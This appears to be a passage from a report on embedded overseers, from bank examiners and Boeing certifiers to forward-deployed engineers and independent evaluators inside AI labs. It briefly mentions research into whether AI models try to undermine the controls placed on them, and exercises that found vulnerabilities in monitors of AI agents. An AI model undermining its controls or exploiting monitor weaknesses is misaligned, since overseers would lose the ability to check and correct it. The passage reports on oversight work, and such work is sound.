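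Working inside the bank can also make examiners deferential. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His confidential 2009 report described staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors and too willing to accept the banks' views. One person told him they had seen "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job.

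The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including the lawyer Carmen Segarra, whom it placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and dismissed her after seven months. Segarra had secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014. In some of the recordings, her colleagues worry about how Goldman will react to criticism. The New York Fed denied dismissing her because of her findings, and a court rejected her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right about Goldman.

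Embedded examiners can miss serious problems even when there are many of them. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. A Senate subcommittee found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the trading unit had broken the bank's own risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The bank withheld some information from the OCC, but the OCC also did not follow up on the reports of broken limits it received.

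### Boeing employees who certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers approve much of the design work on its behalf. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them. The Boeing employees had skill and access that an outside inspector might lack, but Boeing set their pay and decided their promotions.

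Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

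A whistleblower also gave the committee Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences for them if they reported it. The survey can't show how many gave in to the pressure, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But Boeing had no reason to exaggerate the problem in its own survey.

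Congress responded in 2020 with a law that prohibits managers from interfering with these employees and gives the FAA a role in selecting them. An expert panel created by that law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation harder, but that it was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and temporary layoffs.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

For about a decade, Microsoft used engineers abroad, some of them in China, to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems that held unclassified data at impact levels 4 and 5. Because the rules kept foreigners from handling sensitive data directly, the company used "digital escorts", American citizens with security clearances. A foreign engineer explained what needed fixing and supplied the commands, and the escort entered them. ProPublica described the arrangement in July 2025 in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could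 Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*.

The escorts could see every command, but many could not tell what it would do. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience, and one job advertisement offered $18 an hour. One escort told ProPublica that they had no way to know whether the engineers' work was malicious, so they trusted that it was not. Microsoft replied that escorts received training and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. ProPublica did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to spy. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, said he had not known about the use of escorts.

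Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days. In August Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an outside audit of the escort programme and a separate department investigation. The following month, new cloud rules barred staff from adversarial countries and required escorts to have technical knowledge of the systems they supervise.

### Where the forward-deployed engineer fits

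| | Employer | Access | Technical skill | Power to stop work | Protected reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspector | Regulator | Like a plant employee's, by law | High | Through the NRC, which can close a plant | Direct to the NRC |
| Bank examiner | Regulator | The bank's records, by law | High, though uneven on complex trading | Through the regulator's orders | Direct to the regulator, with mixed results |
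| Boeing's certification staff | Boeing | Design and test data | High | Could withhold an approval | Weak before 2020, stronger since |
| Digital escort | Microsoft or its contractor | Every command | Often too low | Could refuse to enter a command | General protection for contractors' staff |
| FDE at the department | Vendor | Unknown | High on the model, lower on law and operations | Unknown; none published | Unknown |

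An FDE is much better qualified than an escort to judge what a model is doing. But an engineer who has to decide whether an intelligence request is lawful is in a similar position to an escort looking at an unfamiliar script. Unless a lawyer with the same clearance can help, the engineer may have to trust whoever made the request.

Boeing's staff had to find fault with their own employer. An FDE should have an easier job if the vendor wants to know about misuse, because they would be finding fault with the vendor's customer. If the vendor doesn't want to know, the engineer is as exposed as Boeing's staff were, because the vendor decides the engineer's pay and promotion.

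A federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a violation of law related to a contract, to Congress or an inspector general. It may not help an FDE much. The law refers to contracts and grants, whereas OpenAI has an "other transaction agreement", so a court might have to decide whether it applies. It also may not cover reports about a lawful use that crosses one of OpenAI's red lines.

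The failures at Davis-Besse and the New York Fed show that an independent employer does not guarantee good oversight. But when a nuclear inspector or a bank examiner failed, an inspector general or Congress could investigate and publish the findings. Nobody has said who, if anyone, would review the work of an FDE who missed a problem on a classified network.

### An overseer whose employer profits from use

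A vendor that charges by use earns more when a customer sends more requests, and one that charges a fixed price still wants a renewal. Either vendor benefits when an FDE makes a targeting tool popular with a command, and risks losing income if the FDE reports the command for misusing the tool.

Heidy Khlaaf saw a similar conflict of interest in the AI companies' risk forecasts for the Pentagon. She told The Intercept that the forecasts have included little evidence and tend to emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. She called leaving such judgments to the laboratories a "subversion of democratic processes" and would rely on independent assessment instead. Khlaaf was not discussing embedded engineers, but her argument applies to them if their reports are the main evidence that a customer respects the red lines.

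Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher who criticised the engineers' close work with the department, also concluded from the contract papers that the companies' staff are more closely integrated into military AI than outsiders had understood. She said this "casts some doubt" on the limits the companies claim to have set. Close contact alone is a weak reason to doubt those limits, since nuclear inspectors spend years beside plant staff and have found faults that the plants missed. Her point is stronger for staff who are paid to make the system succeed.

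Anthropic justifies embedding evaluators in its own offices by arguing that insiders see more than outsiders. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports the company's comparison with banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its risks better than any outside observer. The evidence from banking supports the argument, but bank examiners work for the government, and an insider's knowledge helps the public only if the insider is free to pass on bad news.

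A vendor's wish to protect its reputation is also an unreliable safeguard against misuse. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing around $20 billion, yet the fear of such a loss did not make its managers listen in time. Misuse also damages a vendor's reputation only if it becomes public. Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 after a newspaper investigation, and secrecy makes such an investigation much less likely on a classified network.

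People also move between the department and its suppliers. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Secretary of the Army two months earlier. He will advise the company's government and business partners on using AI for national security. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, saw possible conflicts of interest and called the appointment part of a trend (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

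Driscoll reportedly left after clashes with Hegseth, so he is unlikely to secure favours from the secretary. The more general concern is that officials still in office who hope to work for OpenAI in two years may be reluctant to ask awkward questions about its engineers today. Research on banking gives some reassurance. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of a large sample of bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. This suggests that banks were paying for expertise rather than leniency. However, the market for AI suppliers is far smaller, and a few companies could hire most of the officials who deal with them.

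### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a different kind of embedded overseer, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI laboratory with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the two companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

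Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess. Accenture is also one of the consultancies whose staff Anthropic is training as FDEs, so it would assess a company whose products its own engineers install.

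The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October is closer to the proposal. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without approval, although Anthropic can remove material in a few categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say so publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

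Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR has already shown some independence. In May, before it had this access, METR (2026) published a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

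Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs still thinks the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointing out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. But METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which smaller teams, one tester at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor each company's AI agents.

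OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ between assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Selected models, data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
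| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Pre-approved employees, others through OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI provides |
| Publication | No approval needed, limited removals | OpenAI may request removal of confidential material | The same, and nothing on internal-only models |

Apollo Research has six people working on its embedded evaluations pilot. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo considers it essential to be free to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give the unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

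Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* he welcomes the programme but says it falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve members of some teams and choose whom they interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors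 can ask to speak to other employees.

Employees may be wary of speaking to them anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up, and an FDE with doubts about a customer might be too.

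These evaluators could test some of what OpenAI promised the department, such as the accuracy of a surveillance classifier before it goes onto a classified network, but they could not see what the department does with the model afterwards. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, and OpenAI's first assessments cover models in training and in use within the company. A neutral auditor like the one Alex Turner proposed would also need access to the customer.
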